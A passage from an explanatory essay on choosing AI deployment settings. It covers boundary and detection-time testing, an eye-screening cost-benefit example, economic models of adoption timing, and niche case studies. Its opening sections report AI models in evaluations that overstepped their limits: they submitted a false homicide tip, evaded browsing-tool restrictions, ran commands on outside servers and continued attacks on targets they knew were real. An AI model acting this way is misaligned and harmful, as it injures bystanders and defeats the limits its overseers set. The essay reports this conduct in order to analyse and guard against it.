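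The second case of delay involved tasks on randomly selected web pages, not hacking exercises. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for these pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a site that collects tips on unsolved murders in Philadelphia, and the model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Police found out when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The 81-day delay includes both the time to detect the tip and the time to report it.

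The tip did little damage. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The public code library's security system removed the harmful software. In both cases, the safeguards that limited the harm belonged to outsiders who didn't know they were part of a test. A developer can't count on every outsider having such safeguards, and 81 days would have been long enough for detectives to waste time on a false lead or raise a family's hopes.

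Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and several other actions. Models also ran commands on an outside server, got around restrictions on access to data and evaded the limits of their own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. These cases still matter for estimating who could be harmed, because an AI that can submit a form can affect strangers, and a great many ordinary AI products can do that.

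### Can the model's own judgement serve as a limit?

A developer might hope that a capable model would recognise a real target and stop, even if the network was open. In July, Anthropic was fairly optimistic about this. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, and noted that its most recent model had stopped once it realised its target was real.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Researchers reran the model that had stopped its attack, starting from various points in the record, and it continued in most cases, so the original stop may have been luck. They also edited the record of the published-software case to make it clearer that the environment was real. The model in that case, Claude Mythos 5, mostly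 continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so they might behave better in a real one. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. It also says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Even so, a limit that fails 30% of the time in a test should not be the public's only protection from a system.

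The British government's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate in Anthropic's July review was 0.004%.

The two rates are not directly comparable. The institute counted a wider range of actions, in runs of one model with a known open internet connection, while Anthropic's total covered many tests in which a model could have got online. But the gap shows that a value of *p* taken from a large pool of mostly harmless runs would be misleading for a setting with a more capable model and more access. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

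### Test the boundary and the time to detection

A setting should count as low-exposure only after tests of both the limit on whom the system can reach and how long a failure takes to detect. Until then, the estimate should use the number of people the system could reach if the limit failed, and the longest time a failure could plausibly go unnoticed.

Suppose a clinic wants to try an AI that manages prescriptions for its 200 patients. In its plan, the clinic assumes that the AI can't reach any other records and that staff will catch a failure within a day. If the clinic's computers are connected to a regional system with 50,000 patients, *R* is 250 times larger than planned. If nobody looks at the logs until a quarterly audit, *T* could be 90 times larger. Together, the two mistakes could make the expected harm 22,500 times the planned figure, without any change in the AI.

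Someone who did not build the system should test the limits by trying everything they forbid, from inside the setting and with the same permissions as the AI. The tester can use dummy patients and a harmless outside address, so that a failed limit hurts nobody. Where two organisations share the work, each should write down what it believes the other has closed off, and the two should compare what they wrote. Anthropic and its partner had different beliefs about the same connection, and a short document might have revealed the difference.

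To test how long detection takes, the host runs an unannounced drill. It plants harmless errors, such as a prescription for a dummy patient at an obviously wrong dose, without warning the staff who monitor the system. It then records how long they take to notice, stop the AI and contact the person who would have been affected. The slowest result is a better guide than the average, because harm keeps accumulating until someone acts. Outsiders may be the first to see a failure, so they need a phone number or address to report it to, and the drill should include a report from one of them.

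In these tests, staff can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and Anthropic's checks before release had never included an exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. The clinic should therefore treat the result of a drill as the shortest likely *T*. It must also repeat the boundary test after every change of model, supplier or connection, since a more capable model may get through a boundary that stopped the last one.

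If a limit fails its test, the host can repair it, remove the access that makes it necessary, or accept that the setting has high exposure. Anthropic took the second option when it cut off the live web in all its internal tests, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. This protects outsiders, but it makes the tests less realistic, and the developer may learn less about how its models behave on the live web.

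## Compare the settings with numbers, and consider waiting

Once a decision-maker has estimated the benefit and possible harm in each setting, the next step is to put them on one scale. The example below does this for an AI that screens eyes for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor. The example is invented, but several of its numbers are close to real ones.

If the AI works properly, it detects the disease in 87% of the people it screens who have it. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw, such as trouble with one make of camera, that cuts this to 50%. Human screeners detect 90%. The developer can start in one of two places, and the AI would take over all the screening there.

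| | Rural clinics | City chain |
|---|---|---|
| People with diabetes | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who have the eye disease | 8% | 3% |
| Share screened now, by humans | 30% | 85% |
| Share screened with the AI | 80% | 95% |
| Cases found now | 108 | 2,295 |
| Extra cases found if the AI is sound | +170 | +185 |
| Extra cases found if it is flawed | +52 | −870 |
| Expected extra cases | +159 | +79 |

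In the rural clinics, 400 people have the disease. Human screeners see 120 of them and find 108. A sound AI would see 320 and find 278, which is 170 more. A flawed AI would find only 160, but that is still 52 more than now. The expected gain weights the two results by their probabilities, with *q* as the chance of a flaw:

$$\text{expected gain} = (1-q)\,G_{\text{sound}} + q\,G_{\text{flawed}} = 0.9 \times 170.4 + 0.1 \times 52 \approx 159$$

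The city has 20 times as many patients as the rural clinics but half the expected gain, because humans already screen most people with the disease there. The AI reaches 300 people with the disease who now go unscreened, and if it is sound it finds 261 of them. It also replaces human screeners for 2,550 people with the disease. Even a sound AI is slightly worse than a human, so it misses 76 or 77 cases in this group that a human would have found. With the flaw, it misses 1,020 such cases, far more than it adds. The rural clinics have less to lose because only 30% of people there are screened now.

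### How likely the flaw has to be

Nobody knows the true chance of a hidden flaw, so it is more useful to ask how high it could go before the deployment does more harm than good. The expected gain is zero at the break-even probability:

$$q^{*} = \frac{G_{\text{sound}}}{G_{\text{sound}} - G_{\text{flawed}}} = \frac{184.5}{184.5 + 870} \approx 17.5\%$$

If the chance of a flaw is above the city chain's break-even point, the chain should expect to find fewer cases with the AI than without it. The rural clinics have no break-even point, because even the flawed AI improves on what they have. The city is the better choice on this measure only if the chance of a flaw is below about 1.5%.

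Past recalls give a rough estimate of *q*. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* counted 43 recalls among 903 devices, or 4.8%. If *q* is 4.8%, the expected gain is 165 cases in the rural clinics and 134 in the city. This estimate could be too high, because a recall can concern a much milder fault than one that halves the detection rate, or too low, because a flaw that nobody has found leads to no recall.

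The break-even probability also depends on how quickly someone notices a flaw. The table assumes that this takes a full year. If the city chain caught the flaw after three months and went back to human screening, it would miss about 218 cases instead of 870, and the break-even probability would rise from 17.5% to 46%. A chain whose tests show that it would catch a flaw quickly can therefore accept a much higher chance of one, as long as it still has human screeners to go back to.

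The city could also change the task by offering the AI only to people who have skipped their examination and leaving everyone else with a human. The AI would then find 261 extra cases if it is sound and 150 if it is flawed, with an expected gain of 250. That is better than both original plans, and the gain can't fall below zero. But the two groups would be hard to keep apart, because people who now see a human may prefer a ten-minute test at their usual clinic. If all of them switch, the expected gain falls back to 79.

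### From cases found to people treated

Suppose that 40% of rural patients and 90% of city patients get treatment once their disease is found. The expected gain is then about 63 people treated in the rural clinics (159 × 0.4) and 71 in the city (79 × 0.9), so the ranking reverses.

Gaps of this size exist, but location does not always predict them. In the six studies that Leigh and colleagues reviewed, between 35.5% and 89.1% of referred patients attended follow-up after AI screening. The lowest rate came from the United States, in a study that counted only appointments at one university's eye institute, and the highest came from Thailand. A host should therefore measure its own rate rather than infer it from how rural or rich the area is.

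The city's lead disappears if the chance of a flaw is above about 11%, barely more than the 10% in the example, or if the AI improves follow-up in the rural clinics, which Leigh and colleagues' results suggest is possible. If 30% of rural patients got treatment after human screening and 40% after AI screening, the rural gain would be 74.

The two gambles also differ in ways that can't be seen from an average. In the city, there is a 90% chance that 166 more people get treatment and a 10% chance that 783 fewer do. In the rural clinics, either 68 or 21 more people get treatment. The city is slightly better for a decision-maker who cares only about the expected total. One who gives extra weight to making people worse off than before, or who suspects that the 10% is a guess, would probably choose the clinics.

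### What the totals leave out

The largest omission from this comparison is false alarms. IDx-DR, the first autonomous screening device, wrongly flagged 9.3% of people without the disease, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. If human screeners raise false alarms at the same rate, the AI adds 214 in the rural clinics and 902 in the city because it screens more people. For each extra case it finds, it raises between one and two extra false alarms in the clinics and 11 in the city, where the disease is rarer. If the city's human screeners wrongly flag only 1% of healthy people, the AI adds about 7,700 false alarms there. Each false alarm takes a specialist's time, which may delay treatment for people who are going blind.

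Photographs that the software can't read are another omission. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* reports that the same device found 90% of cases among patients for whom it returned a result, but only 53% among all 1,716 patients. An ophthalmologist who read the photographs had a similar drop, from 78% to 48%, so the drop was largely due to the photographs themselves. The 53% looks much like the invented flaw, but missing results are less dangerous. Staff can see which patients have no result and send them to a specialist, whereas a patient affected by a hidden flaw gets an ordinary negative result and goes home. If staff referred everyone without a result, 900 of the 1,716 patients would need a referral, and the screening would miss only two severe cases. A rural clinic may be unable to refer half of its patients, though, and those without a result may get no examination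 at all.

The totals also give every case equal weight. People who have gone years without an examination may have more advanced disease, which would favour the rural clinics. Costs could favour either place. The rural clinics would spread the price of cameras and training over fewer patients, but the city may have to pay for both the AI and its human screeners if it keeps the screeners as a fallback.

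### What waiting is worth

Instead of starting now, the developer or the city chain could wait a year. People who would have benefited would go without in the meantime, so waiting is worthwhile only if the decision-maker will know more afterwards and can still act on it. Economists call the gain from being able to choose later, with more knowledge, option value.

We can use the city's numbers to see when it matters. Suppose the chain sees a similar group of patients in each of the next two years, and a year of use would reveal any flaw. The table gives the expected number of extra cases found over both years.

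| | Chain can go back to human screeners | Chain can't go back |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 245 | 158 |
| Wait a year, and the flaw comes to light anyway | 166 | 166 |
| Wait a year, and learn nothing | 79 | 79 |

Waiting gives up the first year's expected gain of 79 cases. If the flaw is discovered in the meantime, the chain avoids a 10% chance of losing 870 cases in the second year, an expected saving of 87 cases. Waiting is therefore slightly better for a chain that can't go back, perhaps because it has laid off its screeners. A chain that can go back should start now, because it can act on the discovery just as well after starting. If the chain would learn nothing by waiting, then waiting is the worst choice in both columns.

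When a decision is hard to reverse, a longer horizon strengthens the case for waiting. Over ten years, the chain expects 790 extra cases if it starts at once and can't go back, and about 1,490 if it waits a year and learns whether the AI is sound.

The decision to wait therefore depends on whether the host can undo the deployment and on where new knowledge comes from. Four recent economic models treat these questions more formally, and they lead to different advice largely because they are based on different assumptions about learning.

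### If knowledge comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

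A sector should switch when

$$\text{gain this year} > \mu \lambda \eta \times \text{loss if locked in}$$

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is the disastrous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes the damage and the output the sector could have produced with the old technology, added up over all later years.

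Because *μ* falls over time while the technology improves, adoption should be gradual, starting with sectors where a disaster would do little damage and ending with the most dangerous. In the paper's illustration, *μ* starts at 20%, a disaster would take an average of 20 years to occur, half of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the yearly damage is one to five times what the sector produces. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. The paper's formula implies that *μ* falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40.

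In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large. Raising its growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% a year lengthens the time to full adoption from about 40 years to almost 60. This is because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefit lies far in the future. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth instead justifies more adoption.

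The exact number of years should not carry much weight. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a yearly loss that starts at $1 and grows at 2.6% counts as $71 today, while one that grows at 3.8% counts as $500. Much of the extra delay arises because the growth rate is close to the discount rate, and the discount rate is a choice about how to value the future. The starting 20% is also uncertain. It is double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk.

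Which sectors should adopt AI first depends less on these figures. Companies left to themselves adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage, and they may start in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax on AI use would slow adoption in every sector but would not correct the order. Separate taxes for each sector would correct it if a regulator knew enough to set them. A simpler policy is to bar AI use until a set date in the sectors where it could do the most damage, and let the others choose freely. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a supervised trial that relaxes a rule. The regulator would still need to know roughly where AI could do the most damage.

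In the eye-screening example, this approach would open the rural clinics first and hold back the city. It does not cover how the clinics' experience should affect the date for the city because, in the model, society learns equally fast whether many sectors use the technology or none do. The paper describes this assumption as a simplification and argues that many misuses can come to light without wide adoption. It also accepts that early use might help people learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

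### If knowledge comes only with use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that one assumption. Its model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses the AI, so nobody learns anything if nobody uses it. Gans calls this "learning by doing" and Acemoglu and Lensman's version "lab learning."

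Suppose that people can withdraw the AI after the first period. Let *b* be the benefit in each period, *d* the damage if the AI is harmful, *μ* the probability that it is, and *δ* the weight on the second period. Full use from the start pays off if

$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b > 0$$

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The third is the benefit in the second period, which people get only if the AI has proved harmless, since otherwise they stop using it. Because of this third term, early use can be worthwhile even when the expected result of the first period is negative.

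With the city's numbers and no discounting, the break-even chance of a flaw rises from 17.5% to about 30%. At a 25% chance, the chain would expect to lose 79 cases in the first year but gain 138 in the second, because it would continue only if the AI had turned out to be sound. A chain that refused to start would avoid the first-year loss but would never learn that the AI was probably safe.

If people can't withdraw the AI, Gans's advice depends on what they expected beforehand. Someone who thought the AI was worth adopting on current evidence should start smaller, to avoid locking in a mistake. Someone who thought it wasn't worth adopting may have reason to try a little of it, if a good result could change their mind. With lab learning, the prospect of learning more never speeds up adoption, and it slows adoption only when people can't withdraw the AI and were inclined to adopt it.

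This is a serious objection to simply pausing. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short account of the argument, says that a pause is worthwhile only if someone learns about the harms during it.

But Gans's case for speed assumes that people learn about AI's harms in proportion to how widely they use it. In his model, a trial on 1% of the population has only a 1% chance of revealing a harm, so people who want to learn must adopt on a large scale. If a small trial taught almost as much as a large one, a decision-maker could learn most of what a large trial would show at little risk. Gans seems to favour small trials in practice. In a newspaper-style commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends more small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

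### Which harms need use to reveal them

Neither assumption about learning holds for every harm, so a decision-maker has to consider each harm separately. The developer can find a flaw in how the software reads photographs without any patient relying on the software, by collecting images from the clinics' own cameras, having specialists grade them, and comparing the grades with the AI's results. Finding such a flaw depends more on doing this work than on time passing, so the developer would learn nothing about it by waiting a year without collecting the images.

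Stored photographs can't show how the AI will change people's behaviour. A nurse may stop looking closely at a patient after a negative result, or patients may skip their yearly visit to the eye doctor because the AI cleared them. Gans likewise notes that tests before sale work well for drugs and buildings, where the process under study stays stable, but less well where people adapt to the technology. A school can test whether an AI tutor gives correct answers before adopting it, but can't test what pupils will be like after using it for three years.

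Learning that seems to come from waiting often comes from other people's use of the system. A clinic that waits a year may learn a great deal because other clinics have been trying the system, but if every clinic waits, nobody finds out. So Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption can be reasonable for one host and wrong for a national regulator, who decides for every host.

Recalls of medical AI give some evidence for both views. In the study of 903 devices, the typical recall came 1.2 years after authorisation, so the review before sale had missed these faults. But only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had reported a clinical performance study, while *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* cites a share of about half for all authorised AI devices. More testing before sale might therefore have caught some of the faults. The comparison doesn't prove this,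 because a company that skips a clinical study may be careless in other ways. The delay also doesn't show whether the faults emerged because of time or use, since both were increasing.

How much use it takes to detect the flaw depends on how common the harm is. Suppose specialists re-examine 300 people whom the AI has cleared in the rural clinics. They should find about four missed cases if the AI is sound and about 14 if it is flawed. If the clinics treat eight or more as evidence of the flaw, they will be wrong about one time in 25, whichever version they have. In the city, where the disease is rarer, the same certainty takes about 840 re-examinations. Both numbers are far smaller than 100,000 patients, so Gans's assumption overstates how much use it takes to detect this flaw.

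His assumption is closer to the truth for rare harms. If one patient in 10,000 suffers a serious injury, a trial needs about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including even one case. The rural clinics would need years to treat that many patients, and expanding after a trial with no serious injuries would still be partly a gamble.

### Release at once, or test on a few people

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the first users teach the most. In their model, a trial with *n* users yields information with probability

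$$\pi(n) = \left(\frac{n}{\kappa}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *κ* is the number of users that makes it certain and *α* is less than 1. If *κ* is 10,000 and *α* is 0.5, for example, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 32% chance of success. Gans's model would give 1% for the same trial in a population of 100,000.

The other new element is that the developer is more optimistic than society about the harm to other people, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic. Under the best policy, the regulator allows full release at once if the expected harm to everyone is smaller than the benefit to users. Otherwise the developer may release the AI only to a limited group at first, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve it for everyone or order its withdrawal.

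The size of the trial follows from what the knowledge is worth:

$$n^{*} = \kappa\left(\frac{\alpha \Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

*N* is the population size, and the trial never needs more than *κ* people. *Λ* is the expected gain per person from making an informed decision later, divided by the expected net loss from each trial user now. With the same *κ* and *α* and a population of 100,000, a *Λ* of 0.1 gives a trial of 2,500 people. An optimistic developer who believed *Λ* was 0.2 would want 10,000. So the developer and the regulator can agree that a trial is a good idea and still disagree by a factor of four about how many people to expose.

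A tax on harm that occurs can't fix this disagreement, because a developer who expects no harm will not worry about it. A tax set in advance could work, but it would have to correct for the developer's own beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A cap on the number of users works whatever the developer believes.

These results assume a capable regulator. Welfare in the model is measured using society's beliefs, so if those beliefs are too pessimistic, the policy will hold back a useful system. The model also assumes that trial results become public and that trials have no fixed cost. In a group of rural clinics, cameras and training could cost more than the knowledge is worth.

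Guerreiro and colleagues are less convincing on irreversible releases. They find that the regulator should either allow or forbid the AI outright, but they reach this result by giving the second period no weight, which removes any reason to learn. A trial may permanently harm a few people and still inform the decision about everyone else. This is a reason to keep such a trial very small, and it raises the question of who can fairly be asked to join.

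### Prepare now, commit later

In the models so far, learning means finding out whether the AI is harmful, but a host also has to learn how to use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot or wait, while the technology keeps improving. A full deployment earns money immediately but may lock the company into software that soon becomes outdated. A pilot earns nothing directly, but the company gets better at using whatever system it later buys.

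A pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than it adds to the expected value of the later decision. How much it adds depends on which lessons will still be useful after the software changes. In one of Tewari's illustrations, the company expects AI to be 80% better by the next period. If a system installed now would gain only a fifth of that improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098, in arbitrary units. If it would gain four-fifths, full deployment is worth 0.358 and the company should go ahead.

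In Tewari's model, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's, faster progress can be a reason to delay, but the danger is obsolescence rather than disaster. Tewari counts only the company's payoff, so a pilot could pass this test while harming patients or bystanders. The figures are illustrations, not estimates, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. The model can therefore help judge whether a pilot is worth its cost, once a separate estimate has shown that the people in it face an acceptable risk.

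Learning to take readable photographs, book specialists promptly and re-examine a sample of negative results would help the city chain with any screening software, unlike a polished demonstration of this year's version. Tewari also recommends deciding which observable result will turn a pilot into a full deployment and which will end it. If the rural clinics go first, the city chain could agree in advance to proceed only if the 300 re-examinations find fewer than eight missed cases, and to test its own cameras before dismissing any human screeners.

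## Decide between a high-need niche and an easy commercial market

In the eye-screening example, the rural clinics are a high-need niche and the city chain is an easy market. Deploying in the clinics does far more good per person exposed. The AI screens 4,000 people there and should find 159 extra cases, or about 40 per 1,000 people. In the city it screens 95,000 people and should find 79 extra cases, fewer than one per 1,000. But if the developer charges $40 for each screening, the clinics bring in $160,000 a year, which might pay for one engineer, while the city brings in $3.8 million.

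The city's revenue would pay for a team to find and fix faults, and its volume would reveal them sooner. If one screening in 10,000 leads to a serious injury, we would expect nine or ten injuries a year in the city and one every two and a half years in the clinics. The city's developer would learn faster, but only because more people would get hurt. A city patient who distrusts the machine can see a human instead, the chain can switch suppliers, and either can probably afford a lawyer. Bystanders have no contract to cancel, so these options do little for them.

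The niche has tighter limits, since a handful of clinics can use one make of camera and phone every patient afterwards. It also gives a clearer test of whether the system is worth having, because a poor baseline leaves room for an effect large enough to detect in a small group. The ACCESS trial of eye screening showed a clear gain with only 164 people, while the AI Consult trial in Nairobi was inconclusive with 9,691. In a market, the usual test is whether people keep paying, which depends on advertising and convenience as well as benefit.

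### The theory of protected niches

Strategic niche management is the study of how a technology grows out of a niche. *Regime shifts to sustainability through processes of niche formation* (Kemp, Schot and Hoogma, 1998) sets out the approach for cleaner technologies in fields such as transport. A new technology is usually crude and expensive, so it loses to established rivals before anyone has time to improve it. The remedy is a protected space, such as a subsidised trial with tolerant users, where people put the technology to real use while its backers gradually withdraw the protection.

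*Strategic Niche Management as a Tool for Transition* (Schot, Kemp and colleagues, 1999) gives the approach two aims: to learn whether a technology is desirable, and to speed up its development and use. The first aim is important for risky AI because a niche can succeed by showing that a system should not be developed or used further.

According to Schot and Geels's review of ten years of research, *Strategic niche management and sustainable innovation journeys*, a niche should work if its participants share specific expectations, have a network that includes outsiders, and go beyond collecting facts in what they learn. In a clinic, that would mean asking whether the clinic needs an AI's alerts at all or needs a better laboratory instead, as well as counting how often staff ignore the alerts.

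The results disappointed the theory's supporters. Schot and Geels quote a 2002 book in which Hoogma and colleagues admitted they had been "certainly over-optimistic." Success in a niche led to much less further success than they had expected, and that took five years or more. It also rarely persuaded companies to invest further. Many trials were isolated, and many demonstration projects ended when their funding did. Other researchers blamed too much protection and wanted new technologies to face risk and opposition from the start. Schot and Geels reply that many technologies would never get started without some protection, but they agree that the field had paid too little attention to how to remove that protection in stages.

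Nearly all of this evidence comes from finished projects, so the theory is more useful as a checklist than as a forecast. It also needs to be amended for dangerous technologies, because the protection it describes is only from competition and doesn't keep people safe from the technology. A subsidy protects a technology from competition without harming anyone, but waiving a safety rule may help the developer while harming users.

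### Voyage's taxis in retirement communities

The start-up Voyage chose a niche for its driverless taxis. In October 2017 it was testing them at The Villages, a gated retirement community in San Jose, California. *Voyage Tests Self-Driving Cars in Retirement Communities* (Edelstein, 2017) reports that the community had 4,000 residents with an average age of 76, about 15 miles of road and a speed limit of 25 mph. The taxi service's first passenger was Beverly Clifford, a blind resident who had relied on her husband to drive her (McKnight's Senior Living, 2017).

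Retirement communities combined high need with easy operating conditions. Eight million Americans aged 65 or over don't drive, according to figures in Axios' *Retirement communities may be perfect for launching self-driving cars*. Slow traffic gives a car more time to react, and Quartz noted that a start-up can arrange a whole community's service with a single owner. Voyage's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, said in Bloomberg's *Self-Driving Cars Could Be Operating Daily In 1-2 Years* that a car with a fault can stop in its lane at 25 mph, while on a highway it might have to keep driving for minutes and cross several lanes to reach the side.

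Voyage planned to move to harder places as its technology improved. In *Our Journey to Driverless Cars*, Cameron compared this plan to how Amazon and Facebook dominated a niche before expanding. Voyage's second site, in Florida, is also called The Villages and has 125,000 residents and about 750 miles of road. A free service began there in February 2019. It covered only a few neighbourhoods, and each minivan had a safety driver.

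Residents of San Jose found Voyage's first cars hard to get in and out of and wanted space for golf clubs, so the company switched to minivans, according to Senior Housing News' *Senior Communities Become Key Testing Ground for Self-Driving Cars*. The San Jose community also had bargaining power. California required $5 million of insurance, but the community demanded more, and Voyage carried double the state requirement. Voyage reported no accidents in the early trials, but with so few cars, this is weak evidence of how often a larger fleet would crash.

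The technical problem remained hard even on quiet roads. Once, about eight wild turkeys surrounded a car, and it could not determine how to proceed. Voyage built a system that let a person drive the car remotely at low speed in such cases. Then the pandemic stopped passenger trips. Voyage's *Autonomous Vehicle TCP Pilot Passenger Service* (2020), filed with California's regulator, and its next filing (2021) list no public rides from August 2020 to January 2021.

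In March 2021 Cruise, a driverless-car company controlled by General Motors, bought Voyage. Voyage had raised $52 million and Cruise more than $8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM-backed Cruise buys self-driving start-up Voyage in talent grab* (2021). Cruise wanted Voyage's staff of about 60, but its spokesman said the retirement communities were "not on our immediate roadmap," Just Auto reported. Voyage had never offered residents a service without safety drivers, and after the sale people like Clifford lost the prospect of one.

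A calculation with invented prices helps explain why Voyage found it hard to stay independent. If one resident in ten paid $100 a month and running the cars took half of that, each community would contribute $60 a year per resident, or $240,000 in San Jose and $7.5 million in Florida. A staff of 60 at $250,000 each would cost $15 million a year, and covering that would take communities with 250,000 residents. Voyage claimed that communities with more than 1.1 million residents were on its waiting list, so the niche looks large enough.

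But the calculation assumes that the cars have no drivers. With a paid safety driver in every car, a ride costs at least as much as an ordinary taxi, and each new community adds to the losses. Voyage therefore had to solve its hardest technical problem, driving without a safety driver, before revenue from the niche could fund that work.

### Zipline's blood deliveries in Rwanda

Zipline, an American drone company, has delivered blood for Rwanda's government since 2016. A health facility places an order, and a drone brings up to three litres within 30 minutes, according to *Using the Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Delivery Decision Tool*. Until 2019 no other company in the world ran a routine drone service for medical supplies.

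Nisingizwe and colleagues published the main evaluation in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2022. They studied 12,733 blood orders that Zipline delivered between March 2017 and December 2019. Delivery took 49.6 minutes on average, including preparation, according to the summary in *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use*. A driver typically took two hours. The drones saved 79 or 98 minutes, depending on how the researchers estimated driving time. This saving matters because a patient in an emergency may need blood within an hour.

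The time saved varies widely around the average. *Using unmanned aerial vehicles (drones) to improve access to blood* reports savings of 3 to 211 minutes, depending on the facility. A health ministry would gain little from a drone that saves three minutes, so even in a good niche it should assess each site before including it.

*Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services* reports that the share of blood that expired before use also fell by 67%, probably because fast delivery lets hospitals share one stock. Suppose 20 hospitals each use an average of four units of a rare blood type a month but sometimes need eight. If each hospital stocks eight, they hold 160 units in total and waste many. One central store needs only about 98 for similar protection, because the hospitals' busy months rarely coincide.

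The evidence that the service improves health is thinner than the evidence that it speeds up delivery and reduces waste. Analyses that Rwanda's health ministry took part in link the service to 51% fewer deaths in hospital from bleeding after childbirth. The same review treats this figure as awaiting independent confirmation. That seems right, because the effect is large and maternity care may have improved in other ways at the same time. For Ghana, a modelling study in *Current and potential uses of drones in healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa* estimated that medical drones cost the government about $107 for each year of healthy life they save, which would be very good value if the model is right.

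By 2026 Zipline had made more than two million deliveries and operated in six countries. It also delivers shopping and meals to homes in the United States, where Walmart is a partner. The home service uses a different aircraft because the original drops its box by parachute, which works at a rural hospital but not in a suburban garden. The newer aircraft hovers and lowers the package on a cable.

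### Why one niche led somewhere

The most obvious difference is who paid. Rwanda's government bought deliveries from Zipline, and one contract covered many hospitals. *It takes a village* (NardaCr, 2019), a summary of an article in *The Economist*, reports that Voyage's rides in Florida were free at first and that the company gave the owners of its two communities a 0.5% stake. Voyage had an exclusive five-year agreement in Florida (Atlantic Council, 2020), but this protection from rivals was worth little because its service wasn't profitable.

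A deeper difference is probably that Zipline's product was useful long before the technology was mature. A drone delivering blood carries no passenger and needs no one on board to take over, so Zipline could offer the whole service while it was still improving the aircraft, whereas Voyage could offer only a taxi with an engineer's assistant at the wheel. In niche management terms, Zipline soon had something close to a market niche, where the buyer wants the product as it is. Voyage stayed in a technological niche, which lasts as long as its backers are willing to fund it.

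The two settings also differed in need. Two hours is a long time to wait for blood, and most of Rwanda's hospitals had no quick alternative. Voyage's retirement communities were partly an easy market that happened to contain a high-need niche. Some residents were in real need, but about 83% of older Americans have a driving licence, and many of Voyage's potential passengers already had a car or a spouse who drove.

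The last difference is how easily each company could expand. Hospitals that order blood by drone also need vaccines and medicines, and much of what Zipline knew about running a fleet was still useful when it began delivering parcels with a different aircraft. Expanding was harder for Voyage. Stopping in the lane was a good fallback at 25 mph but not on a highway, so Voyage had to rebuild part of its safety case.

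Two companies are too few to prove which difference mattered most, and the pandemic hit passenger transport much harder than medical deliveries. Voyage's fate also doesn't show that it should have begun in a city. Cruise did so with far more money, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 (Mathews, 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*). Still, a developer considering a niche can ask who will pay for the imperfect version, and for how long. If only investors will, the developer is betting that it can solve the technical problem before they lose interest.

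### Personal agents and the mass market

Personal AI agents went to the easy commercial market in 2026 rather than a high-need niche. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September for subscribers on its more expensive plans, and on December 2 opened them to people paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, without waiting for an instruction. Meta's rival agent, Muse, spread even faster. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) reported that, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half.

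The market has real advantages here. Subscriptions pay for security staff, a fault that affects one user in a million will soon appear, and a customer who dislikes the agent can disconnect it. But most of these people could already send their own email and do their own shopping, so the agent mainly saves them time. That can add up to a great deal over 10 million people, but no single user urgently needs it.

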